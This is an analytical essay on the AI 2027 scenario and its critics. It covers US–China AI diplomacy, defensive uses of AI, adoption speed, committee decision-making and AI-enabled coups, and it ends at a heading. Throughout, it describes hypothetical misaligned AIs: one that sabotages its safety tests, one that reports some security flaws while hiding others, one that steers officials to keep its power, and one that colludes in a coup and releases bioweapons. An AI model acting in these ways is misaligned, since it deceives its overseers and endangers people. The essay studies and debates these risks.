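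China's leaders can change policy quickly, but equipping a datacentre takes much longer. In July 2021 they banned for-profit tutoring in school subjects and wrecked a huge industry within days. In December 2022 they dropped most of their COVID restrictions within weeks of the first large protests. Yet even in AI 2027, where the General Secretary is fully committed, the Tianwan site is at least a year away from getting enough chips to use all its power. If Xi changed his mind in early 2027, most of the chips would arrive after the Oversight Committee's vote.

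### What the Party has published about losing control

In the scenario, Chinese safety researchers frighten the General Secretary in November 2027 with evidence that AI may be misaligned. The real Communist Party's journal, *Qiushi*, published a similar warning on 16 November 2026. The essay said that an "intelligence explosion" might produce AI whose aims differ from what people intended, and that humanity might not survive it. According to jacquesthibs, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, knows of no starker warning about existential risk in a publication of such standing.

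The essay does not call for slowing down, and some readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change in policy. But other Chinese sources raise similar concerns. China's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0*, from September, lists loss of control among the risks. In February, Zeng Yi, a researcher at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, made the case for caution to a commentator from the Party's main newspaper, under the headline "Better slow than sorry" (China Daily's *Superintelligence development*, 2026).

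American officials would have some reason to be suspicious. A country that is behind gains from a pause whether or not it believes in the danger, since the leader gives up more. In AI 2027, China grows more interested in a treaty both because the General Secretary fears misaligned AI and because he fears the US will use AI to overthrow his government. Either fear could make him keep to a treaty if he couldn't easily cheat.

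### Why the fear matters more than the facts

Even if Ó hÉigeartaigh is right that China isn't racing, most of what AI 2027 describes in America could still happen, because it depends on what people in Washington believe. In the scenario's August 2027, the White House thinks it must continue or lose catastrophically to China, while Chinese diplomats are trying to arrange talks. The scenario is closer to its critics' view of China than they might expect, since its Chinese leaders do want to stop.

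The argument from China also stays the same when the facts change. In October, OpenBrain's leaders say that they can't pause because DeepCent is two months behind and would take the lead. In November, DeepCent is three months behind, and the leaders ask why they should stop when they are winning. If a narrow lead and a growing lead are both reasons to continue, information about China can't change the decision. Both arguments assume that China would carry on if the US slowed down. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Myth of the AI Race, With Alvin Wang Graylin*, Graylin says this is simply wrong.

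If losing to China and losing control of AI are equally bad, a pause is worthwhile when it lowers the chance of losing control by more than it raises the chance of losing to China. Suppose a three-month pause lowers the chance of losing control by 10 percentage points. If DeepCent is two months behind, the pause might raise the chance of losing to China by 30 points, and the Committee should vote against pausing. If DeepCent is nine months behind, the pause might raise that chance by 3 points, and the Committee should vote for it. These figures are illustrative, but they show how an exaggerated estimate of Chinese progress could decide the vote.

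Exaggerating the race could also help cause it. If Chinese leaders hear that the US expects to use superintelligence to dominate them, they have a good reason to start a race they had stayed out of. This is why Ó hÉigeartaigh calls the fiction of a race dangerous. AI 2027 carries the same risk because it describes such a race to an audience that includes people in government.

At least one real company has argued for slowing down despite the competition. In September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that AI companies must slow the pace at which they improve their models, and that democracies should coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible" (quoted in Ferguson, 2026, *AIpocalypse Now*). Four months earlier, his company was urging tighter controls on chips for China. The two positions are compatible, because a larger lead makes a pause safer.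 But if the controls come without an offer to talk, Beijing is likely to notice them more than the call to slow down.

### The talks that have already begun

American and Chinese officials began to talk about AI much sooner than they do in the scenario. Unofficial talks began even earlier, and Tsinghua University's security centre and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds since October 2019 (CISS, 2026). In September 2026 the two governments' trade negotiators discussed AI before a summit (Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues*, 2026). Trump and Xi then met at the White House and agreed to set up a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other.

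The White House called this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which sounds more ambitious than it is because Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and his administration uses "super intelligence" for AI of any kind. The White House said that Xi had accepted the new term, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But the Chinese government's statement used the name "AI Dialogue", according to ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both governments.

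Before the leaders met again in November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release. ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), which covers his speech, also reports that Trump had been reluctant in September to add new guardrails because he wanted to preserve America's lead. The scenario's President reasons similarly. But on 20 November, the day after the meeting in Shenzhen, Trump said he and Xi had agreed to "do some joint guardrails".

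The one specific commitment from Shenzhen is that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement. It goes further than a 2024 understanding between President Biden and Xi, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, points out that China's published record of the meeting gives few details and that neither side has explained how the pledge will work. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

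It isn't yet clear who would staff the incident channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). The channel should be useful if one country's AI agents break into the other's computers, since both would already know that something had happened. Agent-4 is a much harder case. It hasn't harmed anyone, and an American official who thought the US was in a race would not report it, because that would tell China that OpenBrain's best model exists and might be unusable.

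None of these agreements limits what a company may train. AI 2027 was too pessimistic in assuming that Chinese overtures would lead nowhere, but nobody has tested its more important claim, that a President would refuse a treaty to pause. He could refuse in good faith because he couldn't verify compliance. Large datacentres are hard to hide, as the scenario's diplomats observe, but AI 2027 assumes that about half of AI progress comes from better algorithms, which inspectors would miss if they only counted chips. They would also need to know what the chips were doing.

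An agreement of this kind takes time. The first American–Soviet talks on limiting nuclear weapons ran for two and a half years before they produced a treaty in 1972, even though satellites could count most of the missiles. In the scenario, the President turns China down only three months after its first overtures. Officials who started work on testing methods and a hotline in 2026 would be better prepared, but still far from the verified slowdown in *AI 2040*, the team's later scenario.

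### Can allies and smaller countries do more than protest?

Most of the world has almost no influence in AI 2027. The European Union knows little about the most advanced AI because OpenBrain hasn't released its best models there. After the leak, America's allies realise that the US had placated them with "glimpses of obsolete models". They demand a pause, but neither the US government nor OpenBrain agrees to one.

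Europe's AI law has the weakness the scenario implies. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers of general-purpose models up to 3% of their worldwide turnover. But the law mostly applies once a company puts a model on the European market, so OpenBrain could avoid much of it by keeping Agent-4 off that market.

AI 2027 gives too little attention to the supply chain. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips. Taiwan's TSMC makes more than 80% of American AI chips in the scenario, and two South Korean companies make most of the fast memory used with them. The Netherlands, Taiwan and South Korea could together stop the growth of American computing power, yet in the scenario Taiwan is only a place the US and China might fight over.

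Using that power would hurt them badly, because Taiwan and South Korea rely on the US for their defence. It would also take effect slowly. If ASML stopped servicing its machines, factories would produce fewer chips over the following months, but OpenBrain's existing datacentres would keep running. This would hardly affect the outcome in October 2027, when Agent-4 is doing a year's worth of algorithmic research every week, but it could be decisive over five years.

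*Advanced AI: Possible Futures* (2025), from the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, gives other countries a larger role than AI 2027 does. It offers five scenarios instead of one, including an arms race, a plateau in AI progress and a future that depends on diplomacy. Having several scenarios makes it easier to see which outcomes a third country could affect. A European government that reads only AI 2027 might reasonably conclude that it can do nothing until the leak.

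Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of AI Safety Connect, heard at a recent meeting that some African governments feel they have to join the AI race while they are still building power grids and internet connections, and that many countries fear a new technological dependence. He told 张 (2026), in *米埃勒：AI若有20%的概率毁灭人类，我们该怎么办？*, that the US and China should first agree on red lines for loss of control and malicious use, start with monitoring and responding to incidents, and then bring in other countries. He thinks nobody else has much reason to slow down unless those two agree.

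Smaller countries can choose whose AI they use, an option that AI 2027 leaves out. A government that can download a Chinese model a few months behind the frontier doesn't depend on the access OpenBrain allows it. This gives Washington a commercial reason to treat its allies better than it does in the scenario, at least until internal models are so far ahead of public ones that a downloaded model is no substitute.

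## Would the rest of society stand still while one company's AI raced ahead?

A country that runs a downloaded AI model a few months behind the frontier has some independence if a few months don't matter much. In AI 2027's race ending they do, because OpenBrain gets from Agent-4 to superintelligence in about three months. In mid-2030 Consensus-1, the joint successor to the American and Chinese AIs, releases a dozen quietly spreading biological weapons and hunts down the survivors with drones, and nobody has a defence that works.

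Vitalik Buterin thinks the rest of society would not stand still. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), he leaves aside how fast AI will advance and whether superintelligence is dangerous by default. He expects superhuman AI later than 2027, and thinks his argument gets stronger the longer it takes. For the sake of argument, he accepts the scenario's growth in AI power, but objects that only one side gets to use it. In the scenario, he argues, the leading AI gains nearly godlike abilities while everyone else's economy and defences stay about where they were. Yet even for the ending where everyone dies, an infographic in AI 2027 shows cancer and ageing cured and mind uploading available by 2029.

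Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and filters. Many of the defences he has in mind look impossible to roll out in a few years at today's pace. But AI 2027 assumes a faster pace, so today's pace is no reason to rule them out in its scenario.

### Germs, code and persuasion

Buterin would combine several measures against disease. Better ventilation, air filters and germ-killing ultraviolet light might cut transmission fourfold. Tests that detect infection within hours might cut it threefold, and a crude boost to the immune system might cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together, these measures might cut transmission 18-fold (4 × 3 × 1.5). Someone with measles infects 12 to 18 others where nobody is immune, so an 18-fold cut would only just stop measles from spreading.

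Coverage also matters. If half of all infections happened in places without the improved air, that measure would cut transmission by a factor of 1.6 instead of 4. The total reduction would fall to a factor of about 7, and measles would spread. Nearly every school, office and train would therefore need the equipment. Moderna designed its COVID vaccine within days of the virus's genome appearing online in January 2020, but American regulators didn't authorise it until December. A superintelligence could have saved only a few days on the design, so any further savings would have had to come from trials, factories and delivery.

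Buterin thinks partial protection could be enough. An AI that already holds a powerful position has a lot to lose, so it might not attack if there were a good chance that the attack would partly fail. Consensus-1 could wait for a better opportunity, but that would also give the defenders more time.

He admits that he is more optimistic about computer security than most experts. At first, an attacker with a superintelligent bug-finder that nobody else has would find plenty of holes. Once developers have similar tools, they can find the bugs before they release the code, and defenders gain the advantage. His evidence that bugs are getting rarer is weak, because the trendline comes from a survey by an AI research tool. He has a better argument that the scenario is inconsistent. AI 2027 imagines 100 million superintelligent copies thinking 2,400 times as fast as humans, and if they couldn't secure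 the systems that keep people alive, they would hardly be superintelligent in the scenario's own sense.

Secure code also has to reach the machines. Microsoft released a fix for a flaw in Windows in March 2017. Two months later the WannaCry attack used the same flaw to disable computers in hospitals and companies that hadn't installed the fix.

Buterin wants people to have their own AI to protect them from a superhumanly persuasive one. It would run on their device, act in their interest and warn them of manipulation, and it could do this even if it were slightly less capable than the persuasive AI. He gives an early example, Message Checker, a Taiwanese app that scans messages on the user's phone. He doubts that everyone could have such an AI on the scenario's schedule, but thinks it might be enough for the main decision-makers to have one.

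| Threat | Who needs the defence | Slowest step |
|---|---|---|
| Engineered disease | Nearly everyone, in nearly every building | Making and installing the equipment |
| Hacking | Everyone who runs a critical system | Installing fixes and replacing old hardware |
| Persuasion | At least politicians, civil servants and some company staff | Building an adviser they have good reason to trust |

These defences also assume that Consensus-1 doesn't already run the police and armed forces everywhere. Buterin concedes that this assumption may not hold, since governments might get lazy and all depend on one supplier.

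### A data centre in an unchanged world

On Astral Codex Ten, Alexander had already given a reason for the imbalance. Sceptics usually expect AI progress to be slow because research needs more chips and the economy needs time to build factories and change regulations. If both limits apply, AI improves a little, automates a little more of the economy and then improves again, so people have decades to adapt. AI 2027 assumes that better algorithms largely get around the shortage of chips. The whole speed-up can then happen inside existing buildings, which leaves "a data center full of superintelligences in a world which is otherwise unchanged".

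This explains 2027 well, but Buterin's objection is mainly about 2028 to 2030, when AI is rebuilding the economy. For those years Alexander suggests special economic zones, where AIs could build factories without the usual regulations. That would let attack outpace defence, since building a factory in an empty desert takes far fewer permissions than installing air filters in every school. But the same factories could also make filters, so a lot depends on who decides what they make.

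Kokotajlo (2025) answered Buterin point by point the next day in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*. He imagines that in 2028 the leading AIs and their companies buy, team up with or crush their competitors, though the scenario doesn't say so. Almost every discovery of 2028 and 2029 then comes from AIs working towards the same misaligned goals. These AIs can cure cancer and still neglect whatever would protect people from them. If the US government wanted a second opinion, it could ask only DeepCent's AI, which is also misaligned and which it wouldn't trust anyway. Even if France protected its power grid from hacking, it would still face an army of robots built in the US and China.

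Tom Davidson, an AI researcher, thought OpenBrain's staff might notice the neglect. They could ask the AI for its fifty best ideas for defence and separately ask human experts for theirs. If the experts had a great idea that the AI had missed, the staff would have some evidence against the AI. Kokotajlo replied that people would disagree about whether the AI was evil or just had different priorities, as they do about OpenAI. When another commenter pressed him, he accepted that things would be different if the whole company distrusted the AI and demanded these defences, but he was picturing leaders who trust it and a few suspicious employees.

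Kokotajlo's reply makes the plot work by dropping the assumption that society stands still by itself. It assumes instead that two companies gain control of almost everyone who could build a defence, and that no government prevents this. In the slowdown ending, the President arranges the American merger himself. The race ending leaves this step out, although without it the biological weapons might well fail.

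### Two months behind or twelve?

Kokotajlo would be more hopeful if several American companies stayed within three months of the frontier during the speed-up. He thinks even a six-month lead is probably too big. So the disagreement turns largely on the lag between the best internal model and the best one that independent defenders can use. Here is what two different lags would mean on the race ending's dates, if each stayed constant:

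| | Two-month lag | Twelve-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders' best model when OpenBrain reaches superintelligence in December 2027 | Agent-4 | Agent-1 |
| Defenders have their own Agent-5 | January 2028 | November 2028 |
| Defenders have superintelligence | February 2028 | December 2028 |
| Time left before the attack in mid-2030 | About 28 months | About 18 months |

The lag matters less for filters and sensors than one might expect, because even the slower defenders have a year and a half to use superintelligence. Davidson similarly told Kokotajlo that a six-month delay seems tolerable, since physical equipment takes years to roll out anyway, and so does an AI takeover.

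For hacking and persuasion, the lag could decide the outcome. An attack on software can take minutes, and defenders twelve months behind would have only Agent-1, which Kokotajlo and colleagues compare to a "scatterbrained employee", to use against a superintelligence. Agent-5 would also have advised the White House for a year before anyone else had an adviser of similar ability. It could use that year to prevent anyone else from ever getting one, so a long lag probably wouldn't stay constant.

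Even two months is a long time at the scenario's speed. In October and November 2027, with Agent-4 doing the research, AI advances as much as it would in more than four years without AI's help, compared with four months' worth of progress in January and February that year. So even if the race is close when the speed-up starts, rivals may be unable to keep up by the end.

The more realistic lag depends on who the defenders are. Anthropic and OpenAI are at most a couple of months apart, but a rival that also keeps its best model in-house doesn't protect anyone else. Alexander put open models one to two years behind the leading companies in 2025 and expected that to continue. Epoch AI's average lag for Chinese models is shorter, at seven months, but it compares only public models. If American companies typically keep a model for two months before releasing it, the true lag is about nine months,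 much closer to twelve than to two.

Cheaper models let more defenders use AI but don't shorten their lag behind the newest models. Hindustan Times' *Today's AI infrastructure could be toast tomorrow* (2026) argues that AI is becoming cheap enough for customers to own and run, so they will have less reason to rent it. Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was falling about 13-fold a year. At that rate, the annual cost of running a model could fall from $100,000 to less than $8,000 in one year. Many more hospitals and town councils could then afford the model, but it would be a year old.

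### Could OpenBrain afford to keep its best models secret?

Secrecy keeps the lag long, but it also costs money, an objection that Inference Magazine's *Review: AI 2027* raises while accepting much of the technical forecast. The reviewer agrees that AI is on track to match the best engineers on any coding task some time between 2027 and 2035, but doubts that this would make AI research five times as fast, as AI 2027 assumes. The reviewer estimates that research would be between 20% faster and three times as fast.

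The reason is that researchers already have more ideas than chips to test them on. In the scenario's March 2027, 200,000 copies of the coding AI share about 5 million H100s' worth of computing power for experiments, or about 25 each. The reviewer would expect a laboratory with 33,000 copies and 6 million H100s to do better. This is a good argument about the balance between copies and chips, but the range now looks low. METR's figures for Anthropic imply a multiplier of about 2.4 to 3, and coding has yet to be fully automated.

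The review's point about money is more relevant to society. AI 2027 has companies use 80–87% of their computing power for research in 2027, which is possible because it expects the leading company to earn about $120 billion a year by mid-2027. OpenAI didn't expect to earn that much until 2029. A company with less revenue has to sell its best models to pay for the next ones, so customers and foreign governments see what those models can do. The reviewer therefore dismisses the scenario's portrayal of allies as ignorant and powerless as "a Bay Area bubble view".

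Investors' money could make up for the customers a company gives up by keeping a model in-house for a while. According to Rike and Buchanan (2026), in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*, Anthropic's shares closed up 17% on its first day as a public company in November. Shareholders evidently will pay for growth that hasn't happened yet, but they would also want to know what the company was spending their money on.

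### How quickly do organisations change?

A hospital doesn't benefit from an AI model, even one that everyone can buy, until it works out how to use it. This point is central to *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, which the Knight First Amendment Institute published twelve days after AI 2027 came out. They count electricity and the internet as "normal" technologies, and expect AI to change the world as much as those did, but over decades.

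Narayanan's slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, divide the process into four stages. Researchers invent a method, such as the language model. A company turns it into a product, such as an AI code editor. Early adopters build simple apps with it, and eventually organisations, laws and habits adapt. Faster research speeds up only the beginning. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* argues that people who have access to AI don't necessarily use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day.

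They also wrote that a breakthrough shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, since they expect the effects to come slowly even if capabilities advance rapidly. The mathematical discoveries of 2026 are therefore weak evidence against it.

The AI Futures Project, the team behind the scenario, replied in *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* that the boldest adopters set the pace. Hospitals had been slow to buy AI systems that predict sepsis, but their doctors had meanwhile started asking ChatGPT. The AI Futures Project cites a study in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, while Narayanan and Kapoor cite a survey in which about 12% asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis. The surveys asked different questions, so both figures could be right.

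AI 2027's plot depends mainly on three groups adopting AI quickly: the AI companies themselves, politicians and their staff, and the military. It doesn't require hospitals to do the same. The AI companies have few regulators to satisfy and know their own product better than anyone.

The evidence from 2026 fits this division. METR found that AI was probably speeding up Anthropic's research a great deal. In April, The Irish Times' *Why do politicians want AI to go faster?* (2026) reported Sam Altman saying that adoption outside the industry felt "surprisingly slow" given what was possible. *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* (How to Think About Technology, 2026) went further in November, calling the adoption of generative AI so normal that it was boring. Fewer companies may be hiring office workers, but most institutions still work much as they did before ChatGPT.

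Slow adoption is a bigger problem for Buterin's argument than for AI 2027. A school that takes five years to approve an AI tutor won't fit new air filters in one year. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan pointed out that attackers don't face this delay, because they don't have to wait for an organisation to change before doing harm. So the critics who most dislike AI 2027's forecast provide some of the best support for its picture of a society that can't react in time.

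Buterin could fairly reply that slow institutions would hold up the attacker's factories too. AI 2027 avoids this delay by making its AIs superhumanly good at politics, so that officials clear the way for them. In *AI as Social Technology*, Farrell and Shalizi (2026) object to this whole way of thinking. They compare AGI in such forecasts to the alchemists' universal solvent, because it dissolves human institutions and leaves only progress behind. The comparison fits AI 2027's later chapters better than its earlier ones, in which security clearances and procurement rules still cause delays.

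### What do the two camps agree on?

In November 2025, Asterisk Magazine published *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by Narayanan, Kapoor, three of AI 2027's authors and Nicholas Carlini, a computer scientist who brought them together. They agreed that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, but that if companies develop and deploy strong AGI within the next decade, the result won't be normal at all. By strong AGI they meant AI that can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper.

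Narayanan and Kapoor's main remaining disagreement with AI 2027 is about where strong AGI could come from. They think nobody can build it entirely in a laboratory, because it would have to learn from use in the real world, which limits the pace. AI 2027 expects progress to accelerate dramatically once AI automates AI research. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, one company couldn't race ahead while the rest of society stood still, because it would need society to use its AI before it could build strong AGI.

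They all expected that AIs would still be unable to make scientific discoveries independently in early 2029. That prediction has already failed, because in October 2026 an Anthropic model found the core of a famous algorithm without human input. They also expected that people would still be doing most jobs in early 2029, and so far nothing contradicts that. AI's abilities can therefore advance much faster than its effects on society.

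Narayanan (2026) has since been more explicit about what would change his mind. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, he defended his framework "unless and until" there is a discontinuity, for example because AI starts to improve itself, but still denied that any laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. On 10 November, the same day the AI Futures Project shortened its forecasts, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, announced a research organisation to study self-improving AI and what holds back its effects. They still expect people and organisations to limit the pace of change more than AI's capabilities do.

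The joint statement also supports part of Buterin's case. Its signatories think that spreading AI through the economy is generally good, partly because defenders can use it, and that a secret burst of rapid progress would be dangerous. Kokotajlo separately told Buterin that he agreed about the risks of opposing open models and of relying on a single dominant AI.

### Who can use AI for defence so far?

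In 2026, defenders got help from the most capable models quite early. Anthropic offered Mythos for defensive work soon after announcing it. In November, according to Rike and Buchanan, OpenAI found a major security flaw in Java, a widely used programming language, and Oracle issued a fix. In December, Anthropic and OpenAI warned the government about weak cryptography before telling the public. This is roughly the process Buterin describes, in which someone finds the flaws first and fixes them.

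Hugging Face's defences failed to keep out OpenAI's agents, and California has since sued OpenAI over the break-in.

Defenders could use Mythos themselves, but for Java and the cryptography they relied on the companies to tell them what the models had found. That reliance works as long as the companies want the holes closed and their models report everything they find. A misaligned Agent-5 could report a thousand flaws and hide the ten it needed. Outsiders could catch it only with a comparable model of their own, so they need access to the model as well as a list of what it found. Kapoor and Narayanan think that testing models before release, if done well, could give defenders more time to prepare. But OpenBrain doesn't release its most dangerous models, so outside defenders would need access while those models were still internal.

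Biological defence has made less progress. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has long advocated stopping superintelligence, replied to Kokotajlo's post that even COVID hadn't led to massive investment in defences against the next pandemic. Air filters and ultraviolet lamps were already on sale by then, and governments could have installed them without waiting for better AI.

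## Would leaders hand decisions to AI, and is the hopeful ending believable?

In AI 2027, the Oversight Committee decides whether outsiders may test Agent-4, and the committee's ten members are also the last people with a good chance of stopping the model. In the race ending, they keep using it. Officials then rely increasingly on advice from its successor, Agent-5, until they rarely overrule it.

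### A vote on ambiguous evidence

Each warning sign about Agent-4 could be an ordinary quirk of AI research, and the signs are alarming only in combination. The worried researchers tell the Committee that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project depends on a model they can't trust. Their opponents reply that DeepCent is so close behind that America could pause safely only if it sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty. Both options seem extreme, and the chief executive's compromise of extra training and monitoring sounds moderate by comparison.

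Research on real crises suggests that how a leader runs such a meeting matters a lot. Gregory Herek, Irving Janis and Paul Huth (1987) studied how American presidents and their advisers handled 19 international crises after the Second World War. They checked historians' accounts for seven symptoms of poor decision-making, such as ignoring alternatives or the risks of the favoured plan, and outside experts rated the outcomes. Groups with more symptoms got worse results, with a correlation of about 0.6. But the historians already knew how each crisis had ended, which may have made them harsher about the failures.

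Mark Schafer and Scott Crichlow (1996) studied 19 foreign policy decisions from 1975 to 1993 and found that stress and short deadlines mattered less than the group's procedures and whether its leader was impartial. By that standard, the Committee's biggest problem is a chief executive who only pretends to be neutral.

Groups are also bad at combining scattered evidence. Li Lu, Connie Yuan and Poppy McLeod (2012) pooled 65 studies of groups whose members each held different facts and had to combine them to find the right answer. These groups were eight times less likely to find it than groups whose members had all the facts. OpenBrain's safety team has at least put its evidence into one memo. But most officials can't judge a test of a model's internal workings, so they have to decide which experts to believe.

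The closest precedent for the race vote may be the decision to launch the space shuttle *Challenger* in January 1986. The night before, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, recommended waiting because cold weather might stop the rubber seals from working. Their data was incomplete and NASA objected. Four Thiokol managers then conferred and overruled the engineers, and seven astronauts died the next morning. The managers had far less reason to hurry than the Committee does.

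Leaders sometimes choose the slower option under threat. When the United States discovered Soviet missiles in Cuba in October 1962, many of President Kennedy's advisers at first favoured air strikes. After nearly a week of secret discussion, he chose a blockade. Agent-4 would do about ten months' worth of algorithmic research in six days, so the Committee would have to stop the model without taking the time to think that Kennedy had. Either vote is believable, but voting to continue takes less courage than voting to stop.

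### How persuasive does Agent-5 need to be?

Kokotajlo and colleagues think their story would work even if Agent-5 were only as good at politics as a typical corporate lobbyist. That is easier to believe for some steps of the race ending than for others:

| Step | Why people agree | Would a lobbyist's skill be enough? |
|---|---|---|
| The Committee keeps Agent-4 (October 2027) | Ambiguous evidence, fear of DeepCent | Yes; people make the case themselves |
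| OpenBrain gives Agent-5 more freedom (November 2027) | Good results, no visible harm, the earlier vote | Yes, if the safety evidence looks good |
| Senior officials rely on its advice (December 2027) | It does better work than their staff, and their rivals use it | Yes |
| Generals put AI in charge of weapons (2028) | Fear of China's new weapons | Probably |
| The US and China adopt a joint successor (2029) | Relief at avoiding war | Doubtful |
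| Governments let the AI's factories expand into places where people live (2030) | Huge profits, and nobody left who could refuse | No, unless the AI already controls the government |

The claim that leaders would hand decisions to AI holds up well until about 2028. Once the Committee has voted to continue, Agent-5 only has to keep people from changing their minds, which is much easier than winning them over. Much of the pressure to rely on Agent-5 comes from competition. Some officials refuse to use it, but colleagues call them luddites or dinosaurs, and rivals who use it outperform them.

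But unlike any lobbyist, Agent-5 does OpenBrain's research and prepares much of the evidence the Committee uses to judge Agent-5 itself. A senator who hears from an oil company's lobbyist can also ask an environmental group or a university. In the scenario, nobody else's advice is nearly as good as Agent-5's. The story therefore needs Agent-5 to have a near-monopoly on expertise, but not superhuman charm.

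### Good advice is hard to refuse

Relying on a better adviser is usually sensible. Suppose Agent-5 answers 95% of yes-or-no questions correctly, an official answers 70% correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated. They will disagree on 32% of questions, and Agent-5 will be right in 89% of those cases, so an official who overrules it on instinct will usually be wrong.

The official may then trust Agent-5 on every subject. But a good record on budgets and logistics is no evidence that it would be honest about whether people should supervise it more closely. A misaligned adviser could be right about almost everything and still mislead people on the few questions that affect its own power.

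Experts often follow bad automated advice. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023) asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with suggestions, some deliberately wrong, that supposedly came from an AI. Inexperienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct but 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

A committee may be no safer than one person. In a flight simulation by Linda Skitka and colleagues (2000), two-person crews were just as likely as people working alone to follow a wrong automated instruction or to miss a problem that the automation hadn't flagged. Training people about this bias reduced the first error but not the second. Similar training might not protect the Committee, because the few people who distrust Agent-5 complain mainly about what it leaves out. They think it plays down the arguments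 for anything that would go against its interests.

Officials may be more sceptical at first than AI 2027 assumes. Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore (2019) found that national security professionals gave less weight to an algorithm's advice than ordinary people did, which made the professionals' forecasts less accurate. An official who discounted AI advice in the same way would probably fall behind colleagues who used it.

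Some leaders already consult AI openly. Sweden's prime minister, Ulf Kristersson, said in August 2025 that he often used ChatGPT for a second opinion. The next month, Albania's prime minister named a virtual assistant, Diella, minister for public procurement. Neither gave up any real authority, but both were using models much weaker than today's.

### Does the slowdown ending need miracles?

In his review for MIRI (the Machine Intelligence Research Institute), Max Harms says the slowdown ending contains "a lot of wildly optimistic miracles". He calls it an exercise in hope and considers only the race ending realistic.

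Harms first doubts that Donald Trump or Xi Jinping would take misalignment so seriously. Both are used to leading people, so he expects them to ask for better oversight of the AI they have, even though the problem requires a fundamentally different kind of AI. The objection is fair for the later chapters, but the October vote needs only six frightened committee members, who in the scenario have just faced an enormous public backlash.

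He also thinks AI 2027 overestimates how well people cooperate. He expects that if one country went back to an older model, the other would overtake it, and that if both paused, people who wanted to go faster would take the models to a third country. In the scenario, OpenBrain gets its American rivals' chips and rebuilds its lead, which addresses the first problem, but only if all five rival companies agree to the merger. The scenario doesn't really explain what would stop people from taking the models to a third country.

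Harms is most convincing about the election. The President's side has more seats on the Committee than the opposition, yet the members vote to give both parties the same AI help. Harms dismisses this as "hopium" and expects Trump to seek a third term, using AI to win it if necessary. Even with equal help on speeches and policies, the administration would have an advantage, because it decides when to release a popular new model and announce a peace treaty. In the scenario, it does both within six months of the election.

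The technical work also goes remarkably well. OpenBrain has a transparent but misaligned model in November 2027, an aligned one in January 2028 and a superintelligence in April. The slowdown delays superintelligence by only four months compared with the race ending.

By April, the people in charge are again trusting an AI they can't check. AIs have written most of the tests and most of the argument that Safer-4 is safe. Some researchers beg for more time, but OpenBrain goes ahead because DeepCent is close behind, the same reason that decided the vote in the race ending. The result is better only because the earlier models really were aligned, which nobody at OpenBrain can confirm.

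In the slowdown ending, AI 2027's most hopeful story, China's leaders lose power because they trust their own AI. They let it steer the treaty negotiations, partly because it has passed tests that it may have sabotaged. The AI secretly agrees to let the Americans overthrow them in return for a few per cent more of the resources in space.

Kokotajlo and colleagues accept much of this criticism. They write that the ending relies on optimistic technical assumptions, luck, rude awakenings and "virtuous people winning power struggles". They don't recommend it as a plan, but they think Anthropic and OpenAI are aiming for something like it, and they ask both companies to publish their own scenarios. Harms's objections therefore matter most for any company that is planning for such an ending.

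### Who restrains the Committee?

Even if everything goes right, the slowdown ending leaves a group of 10 to 20 executives and officials in control of the world's most powerful AI, and voters chose the President but none of the executives.

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar explain why this is dangerous. Anyone who wants to seize power today needs help from many people, who can refuse. The Soviet coup of August 1991 collapsed within three days, partly because troops wouldn't storm the Russian parliament. AI could replace the soldiers, officials and engineers a coup needs. Davidson and colleagues worry about AI that openly obeys one leader, AI that is secretly loyal to someone, and a small group with sole access to the most capable models.

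The Committee in AI 2027 takes the first two dangers seriously. The full Committee must approve any change to the AI's rules, and its formal orders outrank those of any single member. Every member can read the logs of everyone's conversations with the most powerful models, so nobody can secretly ask a model for help against a colleague. Some members fantasise about taking over the world but hold back because their allies might lose their nerve or the AI itself might betray them.

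These rules protect the members from each other but do little to protect outsiders. A united Committee could rewrite them, and if it also controlled the AIs throughout the government and the armed forces, Congress couldn't do much about it. Kokotajlo and colleagues expect Congress to regain influence only if the Committee splits and someone reveals what is happening. They also suggest training military AIs not to help with coups and sharing powerful capabilities more widely.

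A fairly modest improvement would be to let a few members of Congress from each party read the logs. Presidents already brief eight congressional leaders on the most sensitive covert operations. Those members might do nothing, but a faction on the Committee could no longer assume that nobody would speak up.

### Losing power without a vote

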